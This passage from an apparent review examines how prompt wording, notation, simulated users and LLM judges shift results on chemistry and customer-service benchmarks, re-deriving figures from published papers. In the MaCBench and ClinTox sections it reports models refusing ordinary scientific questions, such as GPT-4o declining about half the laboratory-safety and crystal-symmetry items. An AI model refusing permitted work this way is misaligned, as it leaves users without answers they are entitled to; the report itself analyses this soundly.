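*ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) varied both the question and the notation. It tested 23 models on 4,484 items in 33 settings, each combining a task with a form of input or output. The models include older open models such as Llama2, models with chemical training such as ChemDFM, and commercial models from 2026 such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

GPT-5 Pro wrote ten templates per task. The researchers checked that all ten meant the same thing and used the first four. For tasks such as counting carbon atoms or comparing two molecules, they combined each template with SMILES and with IUPAC names, which made eight prompts. For some other tasks, such as questions about a passage from the literature, they used a single wording.

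Some of the largest swings in accuracy were on ClinTox, where models predict whether each of 148 drug molecules failed clinical trials because it was toxic. One of the four prompt templates begins "Did the compound represented by", followed by the SMILES string, and another begins "Classify the molecule". Llama3's accuracy ranged from 0.095 to 0.905 across the four templates, and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 0.236 to 0.899.

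#### What the ClinTox numbers suggest

On 148 molecules, an accuracy of 0.095 is 14 right answers and an accuracy of 0.905 is 134, which add up to 148. We would see this if 14 of the molecules were toxic and Llama3 called every molecule toxic under one wording and harmless under another.

Inae and colleagues do not report the individual answers, so this is an inference, but other results in their tables support it. ClinTox is one of the four tests in ChemDIRT's classification category, which ask for a yes-or-no prediction of how a molecule behaves. The others ask whether a molecule blocks BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, whether it crosses the barrier between blood and brain (BBBP), and whether it acts against HIV. Four models had exactly the same accuracy under every template on all four tests:

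| Test | Molecules | ChemLLM and Gemma2 | DeepSeek-R1-Direct and Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 152 | 0.546 (83 right) | 0.454 (69 right) |
| BBBP | 204 | 0.230 (47 right) | 0.770 (157 right) |
| ClinTox | 148 | 0.905 (134 right) | 0.095 (14 right) |
| HIV | 100 | 0.700 (70 right) | 0.300 (30 right) |

The two columns add up to the full test in every row. The simplest explanation is that ChemLLM and Gemma2 answered "no" to everything and the other two answered "yes" to everything. The extraction program could also have produced the constant answer by turning unreadable replies into one fixed label. Either way, these models' results do not change with the prompt and are of no use to a chemist.

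Llama3's other two ClinTox scores can also be worked out from the published mean (0.515) and standard deviation (0.384) over four templates. The only whole numbers of right answers that fit are 25 and 132. So Llama3 answered "toxic" almost every time with two of the wordings and "not toxic" almost every time with the other two. Inae and colleagues recommend the mean as more representative than any single score, but no template produced a score close to 0.515. If three of the four wordings had happened to favour "not toxic", the mean would have been about 0.7.

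Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two classes differ so much in size. Balanced accuracy takes the share of toxic molecules the model gets right and the share of harmless ones it gets right, and averages the two:

- Always "toxic": ½ × (14/14 + 0/134) = 0.5
- Always "not toxic": ½ × (0/14 + 134/134) = 0.5

Although accuracy differs by 81 points between the two prompts, balanced accuracy is 0.5 under both, which is what guessing would give. By this measure, Llama3 showed no ability to recognise toxic drugs under either prompt. But balanced accuracy alone would hide the fact that the model rejects every candidate drug under one prompt and approves every one under the other, which a user needs to know. A study should therefore also report how often the model answered "toxic" under each prompt.

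High scores can also look less impressive when compared with the score from giving every molecule the same answer. ChemDFM-R, a chemistry model that the paper describes as consistently strong at classifying molecules, averaged 0.909 on ClinTox, but calling every molecule harmless would have scored 0.905. Its 0.841 on BBBP is better evidence that it can classify molecules, because the best constant answer there scores 0.770.

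GPT-5.6-Luna fits the pattern less closely. Its lowest and highest scores are 35 and 133 right answers, which add up to 168. Under its worst template it must have failed on at least 99 of the 134 harmless molecules, so it either leaned heavily towards "toxic" or often gave no usable answer. Its best score is one lower than it would get by answering "not toxic" every time. Its balanced accuracy under that template could be from 0.50 to 0.94, depending on which 15 molecules it got wrong. Its mean accuracy of 0.677 implies that the other two templates averaged about 0.79, so a single wording caused much of the spread.

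*Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026), which tested property prediction under 13 prompts, suggests that ClinTox results may also swing because the word "toxicity" leads a model to refuse or hedge. Refusals could account for some of GPT-5.6-Luna's missing answers. But all four ChemDIRT templates contain "toxicity", so the word's presence alone cannot explain why one template did so much worse than the others.

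#### The token limits and the HIV figures

Inae and colleagues allowed only 128 tokens for a direct answer and 256 for models that reason first. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026), GPT-5 needed 1,854 tokens on average to count the bonds between two atoms in a SMILES string. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens may never reach its answer, which would make a wording that encourages longer reasoning look bad. The ChemDIRT scores are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do with a higher token limit.

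The HIV results also warrant caution. To save money, the researchers chose 100 of 4,113 molecules and checked that 14 models scored about the same on the selection as on the full set. In that check, ChemLLM, Gemma2 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 0.95. In the main results, which should cover the same 100 molecules, ChemLLM and Gemma2 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.30. The paper does not explain the difference.

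#### Where the wording mattered less

Scores varied much less across prompt templates on tasks in which the model writes out a structure. ChemDFM-R converted IUPAC names to the correct SMILES string 77.7% of the time, with a standard deviation across templates of only 0.8 points. GPT-5.6-Luna did so 15.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A model can't score on such a task by always giving the same answer, so a wording that shifts its default answer doesn't change its score. Many of the general models showed no variation because they scored zero under every template.

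Defaulting to yes or no doesn't explain all the variation between prompts. In balancing chemical equations, where the answer is a list of numbers, Falcon's accuracy ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 depending on the prompt. Some of that range may come from the format of the replies, but the published scores don't separate formatting errors from chemistry errors.

The notation used for molecules also affected results, but neither notation was always better. Kale-Chem, a model with chemical training, was 27 points better at recognising that two texts described the same molecule when given IUPAC names instead of SMILES strings. Llama2 was 13 points better with SMILES at judging which of two molecules resembled a third. Inae and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the effect, so the gaps are not typical.

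### Changing how the molecule is written

#### One SMILES string for another

Chen and colleagues tested equivalent SMILES strings on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2024, so their results describe older models. For each molecule, software generated several equivalent strings, and GPT-4 ranked them by how confidently it could interpret them. The researchers then replaced the original string with the top-ranked alternative. The prompts also contained solved examples.

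| GPT-4, share of right answers | Original string | Equivalent string |
|---|---|---|
| BACE | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| BBBP | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| ClinTox | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| HIV | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 25.0% | 7.0% |

The decrease on the five property tests included drops of 15 and 17 points, which are too large to call slight, as the paper does. Accuracy is again misleading on ClinTox, where it rose by about a point while the F1 score, which here depends on finding the positive cases, fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

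GPT-4's answers also became less consistent. Chen and colleagues asked each property question five times and measured the entropy of the answers, −Σ P log P, where P is the share of replies that gave a particular answer. Five identical replies give 0, and a four-to-one split gives 0.50 with natural logarithms. On the HIV test, the average entropy rose from 0.060 to 0.292. If every disagreement had been four to one, the share of molecules with inconsistent answers would have risen from 12% to 58%. The unfamiliar spelling seems to have left GPT-4 more evenly split between answers on many questions.

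Scoring may have exaggerated the fall from 25% to 7% in reaction prediction, which looks like the most serious result. An answer counted as correct only if GPT-4's SMILES string exactly matched the one in the answer key. A model given reactants written in an unusual order may well write the product in an unusual order too. The paper does not mention converting both strings to canonical form before comparing them. Without that step, the program would have marked a correct molecule wrong whenever its string differed from the answer key's.

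Reasoning models may depend less on whether a molecule's string is written in a familiar form. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini to name molecules from canonical strings and from strings in random order. The molecules it named correctly from each form overlapped substantially, and at its highest reasoning setting it named 16 molecules correctly from both.

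#### SMILES, names and lists of atoms

Runcie and colleagues compared notations on 78,045 questions, using three sizes of GPT-5 and, for some questions, Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose molecules that entered a public database in late 2025, after GPT-5 was released, so that the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. They also proposed their own notation, MolJSON, which lists the atoms with a label for each, then lists which pairs share a bond. The table shows results for the full-size GPT-5 at low reasoning effort.

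| Task | SMILES | IUPAC name | MolJSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a molecule and count the bonds between two atoms | 92.2% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Write a molecule that meets a list of conditions | 64.0% | 76.3% | 95.3% |

Of the two familiar notations, SMILES was easier for models to read and IUPAC names were easier to write. The gaps between notations were also much wider for writing than for reading. GPT-5 converted SMILES strings to MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time but to IUPAC names only 43.5% of the time. The input was the same in both cases, so the model must have read most of the strings correctly but often failed to write the name. A test that requires the answer as a name or a SMILES string therefore measures the ability to write that notation as well as knowledge of chemistry, and a low score doesn't show that the model misunderstood the molecule.

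Rings caused much of the difficulty. When the target molecule had two fused rings, GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time with MolJSON, 56% with names and 42% with SMILES. In a SMILES string, the two ends of a ring bond may be far apart, linked only by a digit, whereas MolJSON lists every bond explicitly.

All three notations can describe the same structure, but it would be misleading to call the whole difference in results instability. MolJSON lays out the connections, which leaves the model less to work out, so choosing it is prompt engineering. Comparing two SMILES spellings of the same molecule is a fairer test of whether a model's answers depend on surface form.

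### Questions about images

MaCBench is a set of 1,155 questions about images such as laboratory photographs, crystal structures and graphs from patents. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025) used it to test four models from 2024 and ran several experiments on the prompts.

One experiment used questions about plots in US patents and varied a single word, with five runs of every question. The original wording was "image", and the variants replaced it with "diagram", "plot", "figure" or "photograph", or omitted it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was highly sensitive to the change on some questions. The paper shows only the questions on which some model varied, so readers can't tell how large the effect typically is. It also suggests that Gemini's refusal mechanisms may be involved, but in its own count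 only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused any questions.

#### System prompts

Alampara and colleagues also compared five system prompts with none at all, running the benchmark once for each.

| System prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1: expert role and general task | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2: expert role only | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
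| 3: general task only | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 4: laboratory assistant, told to analyse the image | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 5: long and detailed, with methods for particular tasks | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The short prompts made little difference. Telling a model that it has a doctorate in chemistry added two or three points at most. In the paper's own figures, GPT-4o overtakes Gemini by five points under prompt 5, although the paper concludes that the ranking of the models stays the same under every system prompt. GPT-4o's gain of seven points is unlikely to be noise, because five runs without a system prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.01.

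Part of that gain may come from fewer refusals rather than better chemistry. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer about half of the questions on laboratory safety and on crystal symmetry, and 37% of those on hand-drawn molecules. Under prompt 5, its scores rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on safety, from 0.28 to 0.69 on symmetry and from 0.63 to 0.93 on hand-drawn molecules. These three topics account for about 33 of the roughly 80 right answers it gained overall. A prompt that describes a scientist at work probably made the questions look less dangerous. Alampara and colleagues do not report refusals for each system prompt, so readers cannot confirm this from the paper.

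The overall scores also hide large changes in opposite directions. Prompt 5 raised Claude's score for identifying crystal systems from 0.53 to 0.93 and lowered its score on electronic structure from 0.70 to 0.39. The electronic structure topic has only 24 questions, but a drop of about seven correct answers is still hard to dismiss. Someone who uses a model for one kind of analysis learns little from its average score across all of them.

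#### Text in place of a picture

Alampara and colleagues report that models did nearly 35% better at finding the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern when they received the measurements as text instead of as a graph. That is a relative increase, with the average score rising 26 points, from 74% to 100%. Most of the gain came from Llama 3.2 90B, which rose from 30% to 100%, while Claude already got every answer right from the graph. The text also gives exact numbers that a reader of the graph has to estimate, so it makes the task easier as well as changing its form.

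### Extracting data from papers

Chemists also use LLMs to collect results from published articles, and the prompt's effect on this task ranges from barely detectable to very large. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) extracted data on the chemical recycling of PET plastic from 24 papers, with three runs per prompt. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised F1 by 0.025, and using up to five gave no further improvement. Requiring the model to cite the passage behind each record raised F1 from 0.716 to 0.780. The p-values were 0.082 and 0.079, so chance could plausibly explain either gain. The citations are still useful because they let a chemist check each entry.

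At the other extreme, *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys* (2025) reports that an optimised prompt raised recall, the share of relevant entries that the model found, from 27% to 91%. The test used seven papers containing 22 alloys. The original prompt implicitly asked for one alloy per paper, so a model that followed it perfectly could have found only 7 of the 22, or 32%. The model tested found six. Because the optimised prompt corrected the request itself, the improvement is not evidence of sensitivity to wording. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same seven papers they used to tune the prompt, which tends to overstate it.

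### Choosing and improving molecules

In all the studies described so far, a program or a person had to interpret the model's reply. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, found that prompts matter even when the language model writes nothing. They studied Bayesian optimisation, a method for deciding which molecule to test next when each test is expensive. A small statistical model predicts the property of interest for every candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method picks a candidate that looks promising or informative, tests it, updates the predictions and repeats.

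The researchers used the language model only to turn a text about each molecule into a list of numbers for the statistical model. They tried four texts: the bare SMILES string, a sentence for the model to complete with the property's value, a question asking for the value, and the same question with an instruction to reply only with a number.

T5-Chem, a model with chemical training, worked best with the bare molecular string, unlike the general models T5 and Llama-2-7B. Kristiadi and colleagues advise keeping the prompt close to the text the model saw in training, which would also explain why T5-Chem did better with SMILES than with IUPAC names. The extra words may also have interfered, since they are the same for every molecule and don't help distinguish one from another. Neither refusals nor faulty answer extraction can account for this result. The choice of model mattered more than the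 prompt, since T5-Chem did best on most of the problems whichever text it received. These models are now old, and the experiment does not show that today's general models need special wording.

Training on varied instructions can make a chemistry model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Dey, Hu and Ning (2025), in *Large Language Models for Controllable Multi-property Multi-objective Molecule Optimization*, trained models based on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to alter a candidate drug so that some properties improve and others stay the same. They wrote 30 phrasings of the instruction and kept one out of training. Models trained on many combinations of properties were about as successful with the unseen phrasing as with familiar ones, while models trained on a single combination lost more than 5% of their success rate on two of the five combinations.

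The variety of tasks, and not only of wording, seems to have helped, since the dataset included varied phrasings for the single-combination models too. One unseen instruction is a small test, and letting each model propose 20 molecules per attempt probably raised the success rate compared with allowing only one.

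## How much do dialogue results depend on the prompt?

A dialogue test can contain three prompts. One instructs the system under test, and another instructs a language model that plays the user. If a program can't score the outcome, a third prompt tells an LLM judge how to rate the conversation. The score is credited to the system under test, but changing any of the three prompts can change it.

### A customer-service test

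Much of the evidence comes from a test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). Its system prompt contains the company's written policy, and it has tools for reading and changing a database. The model that plays the customer has private instructions about who the customer is and what the customer wants.

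In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but the customer bought this one less than 24 hours ago, so they can still cancel it. The agent therefore has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Afterwards, a program checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed, so no LLM judge is necessary.

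Yao and colleagues wanted to measure reliability as well as average success, so they ran each task several times and reported pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The reported figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 0.21.

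GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, had a pass^1 of 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, much as rewording changes the answers to only some exam questions. The trials also partly test the effect of rewording, because the simulated customer runs at temperature 1 and phrases the request differently each time. But they can't show how many failures the phrasing caused, because the agent's replies may vary too.

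Newer models do much better. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% of the airline tasks and 81% of the shop tasks in English. They also found that about 10% of these tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't settle which of several payment cards to use. The test software also treated empty replies and badly formed tool calls as technical failures, retried them, and left out any trial in which they persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule and 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted those trials as failed. Under the old rule, a prompt that caused more of these errors could have raised a model's score.

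### The system's prompt

The largest published gain from prompt engineering on τ-bench has been reported with two different sets of figures. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "think" tool, which only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning between steps. According to the text of the company's article, pass^1 on the airline tasks was 0.370 without the tool and 0.570 with the tool and an optimised prompt, a relative improvement of 54%. Copies of the article also contain a table that gives 0.332 and 0.584, an improvement of 76%. The two pairs may come from different runs. Depending on the pair used, the model solved 10 to 13 more of the 50 tasks.

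With the tool alone, the score was about 0.40, so most of the gain appeared only when Anthropic added the prompt, which gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The prompt's effect without the tool is harder to judge, because none of the four configurations combined the prompt with the ordinary model or with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before it replies. Extended thinking alone did about as well as the tool alone.

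On the shop tasks, where the rules are simpler, the tool alone raised the score from 0.783 to 0.812, a gain of about three tasks in 115. Yao and colleagues had tried a similar function in 2024 and found no benefit, perhaps because most models then had no training in reasoning that way. Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases.

#### Instructions that carry information

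The policy in the system prompt contains facts the agent can't guess, such as the baggage allowance. When Yao and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where common sense covers most of the rules. The airline result therefore reflects missing information rather than instability. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, which suggests that it had made little use of the policy.

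Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom domain in *τ²-Bench*, where the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection. When they rewrote the telecom policy as step-by-step workflows, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better. When the agent also received the correct list of actions for the task, the workflows lowered both models' scores. Barres and colleagues suggest that the extra guidance confused the models.

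Few-shot examples can also reveal solutions to test tasks. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, dropped all results from one few-shot set-up because its examples included tasks from the test. A model can copy the solution to a test task if both are in the prompt.

The results that remain on the leaderboard show how much scores can depend on the program that supplies the prompt and tools. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 56% with τ-bench's tool-calling program and 18% with another. GPT-5 scored 48% and 30% in two set-ups. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks. The 38-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but chance is harder to rule out for the 18-point gap. The programs may differ in more than their prompts, so neither gap measures the effect of wording alone.

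One line in the original τ-bench prompt asks for output in JSON, a structured data format. Yano and colleagues translated the test into Japanese and found that this line affected some models more than it had in English. Kimi-K3, a large open model, sometimes sent the customer JSON instead of an ordinary reply, which counted as a failure. On 80 shop tasks translated without other changes to their content, Kimi-K3 scored 84.2% in English and 47.5% in Japanese, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.5% and 85.4%. The change of language may itself have affected the scores, so the JSON line may not explain all of Kimi-K3's drop.

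### The simulated user

Everything the simulated customer writes becomes part of the agent's prompt, so changing the model that plays the customer changes that prompt even if the agent's instructions stay the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The table shows the average and standard deviation across three runs.

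| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate as the agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points, with a standard error of √((3.3² + 3.5²)/3), or 2.8 points. The difference is probably real, but it comes from only three runs per model and is the largest of six possible gaps. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training.

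*UserProxyBench* (2026) found a wider range with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average score ran from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. Simulated users can also behave differently and still produce the same agent score. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but on the paper's measure of how well each model played the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.474 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.737.

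#### Mistakes and personas

The simulated user causes some of the agent's failures. Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. The user made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telecom conversations. In 13%, 12% and 6% of the conversations respectively, the error made the task impossible, for instance because the user asked for something that contradicted its instructions. The telecom user made errors less often, probably because it operates a simulated phone, so its answers depend more on the state of the phone and less on how it interprets a page of instructions.

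There is less evidence on how the wording of the user's instructions affects scores. Barres and colleagues gave some telecom users either an "easy" persona, a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, or a "hard" one, a 64-year-old retired librarian who is anxious about technology. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, which is odd if the persona makes the task hard.

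Each of the 114 tasks had only one persona, assigned at random, so the three persona groups contain different tasks, about 38 in each. Some of the difference between the personas may therefore come from the tasks. Running every task with every persona would have separated the effect of the persona from that of the task.

#### Simulated users and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models behaved more uniformly than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably afterwards.

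Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran the shop tasks five times with a simulated customer and picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is close to that average, but the gaps at particular levels of difficulty were much larger. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

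Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are. Some of this apparent difficulty is a selection effect. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so tasks chosen because they failed five times will usually do better when retested, even with the same simulated customer. Selection can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the simulated average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, and chance would have tended to raise that group's score towards it. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large influence.

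The agent also did better for some groups of participants than for others. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 19 percentage points, although one of those two groups had only 22 members. Everyone received task instructions from the same pool, so this is close to a natural experiment on the effect of rewording, although people may also have differed in which details they passed on. Differences between the four countries were small and not significant.

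### The same information over several turns

When a simulated user reveals everything at the start, the conversation is close to a single complete prompt. This matters if models handle complete prompts better, which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction in one message.

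Splitting an instruction into pieces also rewords it, so in a control test the model received all the pieces at once as a list. Performance stayed at about 95% of its original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the decline came from a larger gap between good and bad runs of the same task, and only a little from a fall in the models' best performance. Models often committed to an answer before they had all the facts and then failed to abandon it.

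By the last turn, the model has received the same information whether it came all at once or over several turns. In the earlier turns it has only part of that information, and a person with half the facts would also sometimes guess wrong. Unlike the model, though, a competent person would revise the guess. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the result, but neither is the result sensitivity to wording. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

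*τ²-Bench* makes a related comparison. In one version, the agent receives a written summary of the customer's problem and operates the phone itself. In the normal version, it has to learn about the problem from the customer and guide them through the repair. Barres and colleagues found that the success rate was lower in the normal version, by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. These drops overstate the effect of receiving information gradually, because the agent also has to give clear directions and cope with the customer's mistakes.

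The order in which information arrives may matter less to newer agents. In *UserProxyBench*, the simulated user's most common fault was to disclose facts too early. GPT-5.5's success rate in conversations with this fault was 4.3 points lower on average, but the median difference was an increase of 3.3 points, so the effect was not consistent. When the user strayed from its goal, the success rate was 51.5 points lower. The comparison is observational, and users may disclose facts early mainly in certain kinds of task. Still, it suggests that a benchmark score can look good even if the simulated users behave unlike real ones.

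### The judge

Many conversations can't be scored by checking a database at the end. An LLM judge can rate them and avoids some of the errors that come from scoring with rigid rules, but its ratings depend on the judge's own prompt.

#### Two entries to a 2023 competition

A competition called DSTC11 seems at first to show that dialogue results depend heavily on the prompt. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Teams built programs to rate chatbot replies for appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance. In the English task, the replies had been paraphrased or translated into another language and back. For each quality, the organisers computed Spearman's correlation between a program's ratings and human ratings, then averaged the four correlations.

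One team's "simple prompting" entry reached 0.08. The entry that ranked first for individual replies, with 0.49, came from a team whose paper has the title *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues, 2023). Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023) describe the other team's work in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*. The two teams used very different models:

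| Entry | What produced the ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plátek and colleagues, simple prompting | OPT-30B and TK-Instruct, with random numbers for grammar | 0.08 |
| Organisers' baseline | Two smaller language models, no prompting | 0.34 |
| Plátek and colleagues, best entry | ChatGPT, with similar rated examples in the prompt | 0.42 |
| Mendonça and colleagues, ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT, with a two-sentence prompt and no examples | 0.44 |
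| Mendonça and colleagues, winning entry | ChatGPT combined with specially trained models | 0.49 |

OPT-30B and TK-Instruct, two open models from 2022, often continued the conversation instead of rating it, and the team's program then entered a rating of 3. For grammar, most outputs were unreadable, so the team submitted random numbers. This lowered the team's score relatively little. Assuming the random numbers had a correlation of zero, the correlations for the other three qualities still averaged only 0.11.

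The losing prompt was also no simpler than the winning one, since it contained two solved examples and the winner's contained none. The same team's ChatGPT entry came second overall. The gap between 0.08 and 0.49 therefore comes mostly from differences in the models and in the share of replies that a program could read, and it is very weak evidence about the effect of prompts.

After the competition, Plátek and colleagues ran a better test of the prompt's effect by holding the model fixed. The table shows the correlation with human ratings of appropriateness under one improved prompt.

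| | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Two fixed examples | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Two examples similar to the reply | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Two examples raised ChatGPT's correlation by 0.16. Fewer than 1% of the answers were unreadable, so the gain can't come from answer extraction. The two fixed examples lowered Llama 2's correlation from 0.39 to 0.36 with an earlier wording of the prompt. The examples showed how people had rated other replies, so they gave some information about how people use the rating scale as well as a format to follow.

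Even the good correlations overstate how well a model can judge individual replies, because the test mixed replies from several chatbots of very different quality. The ChatGPT judge that Plátek and colleagues entered reached a correlation of 0.49 for appropriateness over the whole test but only 0.12 among replies that ChatGPT had written. The judge was much better at telling weak chatbots from strong ones than at telling weak replies from strong ones by the same chatbot.

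#### Judge prompts in 27 languages

If a judge's prompt lowers every rating by a point, the rank correlation doesn't change, but a system that has to average 4 out of 5 may then fail. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (October 2026) looked at the ratings themselves in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. Four open models rated texts from 1 to 5 under nine kinds of prompt. The texts were translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions in 27 languages, so the results apply to dialogue only by analogy.

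The researchers divided the variation in more than a million ratings among its sources, much as *Brittlebench* divides variation between items and prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% and the kind of prompt for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that a prompt that raised one judge's ratings lowered another's or left them unchanged. Averaging over the judges would have hidden most of the prompt's influence.

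Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text was the clearest case of results depending on the prompt. Compared with a plain English prompt, the translated instructions raised the average rating by 0.83 points for Gemma 3 27B and lowered it by 0.32 for Aya Expanse 32B. For texts in Yoruba, Aya's ratings fell by 2.16 points on a scale with a range of four points.

Much of Gemma's 0.83 increase may have arisen because the plain prompt happened to make it unusually harsh. Most of the texts were reference answers written by people, and average ratings for answers to questions were generally above 4.5. Gemma gave these answers an average of 2.29 under the plain prompt, but its ratings under the other prompts were in line with those of the other judges. This harshness under one prompt would also inflate the interaction. Aya's losses may instead come from problems in the translated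 instructions, which native speakers checked in only some of the languages.

A change in agreement with human ratings is better evidence that the prompt affected the quality of the model's ratings and not just their level. On translations involving African languages, Aya's correlation with human ratings was 0.40 when the prompt gave it the role of an expert evaluator and 0.22 when the instructions were in the language of the text. Gemma's correlations were 0.42 and 0.46. These prompts differ in strategy as well as wording, so the drop for Aya shows how much a poor choice of strategy can reduce agreement with human ratings.

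#### A case with little movement

Milder changes to a judge's prompt can have almost no effect on average scores. *EnterpriseBench*, by Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), includes 423 simulated consulting job interviews. One language model plays the interviewer and reveals facts about a business problem when the agent asks for them, and another rates the whole conversation. The researchers reordered or simplified both models' instructions while keeping the requirements the same. The nine agent methods they tested averaged between about 6.4 and 8.3, and these changes moved the overall score by at most 0.12 points.

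Yang and colleagues report this as a 1.45% change, which implies a starting score of about 8.3. They say they tested ACE, but ACE scored 7.63 and 7.49 in their main results, so the check may have used other cases or another underlying model. The change is small whatever explains the mismatch.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, only two of the eight gaps between neighbouring agents in the ranking were smaller than the shift of 0.12. The average could still hide larger changes in the ratings of individual interviews. The check also covered only one agent method, and a new prompt could reorder the agents if it raised some agents' ratings more than others'.

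## Does a good prompt for one model work for another?

Most advice about how to phrase prompts has held up poorly when the model, the task or the year changes. Popular prompting advice, such as being polite, giving the model an expert role or asking it to think step by step, seldom comes with a model name or a date. Prompts that contain useful information about the task transfer better, though they usually help the new model less than the one they were written for.

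### "Please" and "I order you"

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School began testing this kind of advice in 2025. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt specified the format of the reply, one left that instruction out, one began "Please answer the following question" and one began "I order you to answer the following question".

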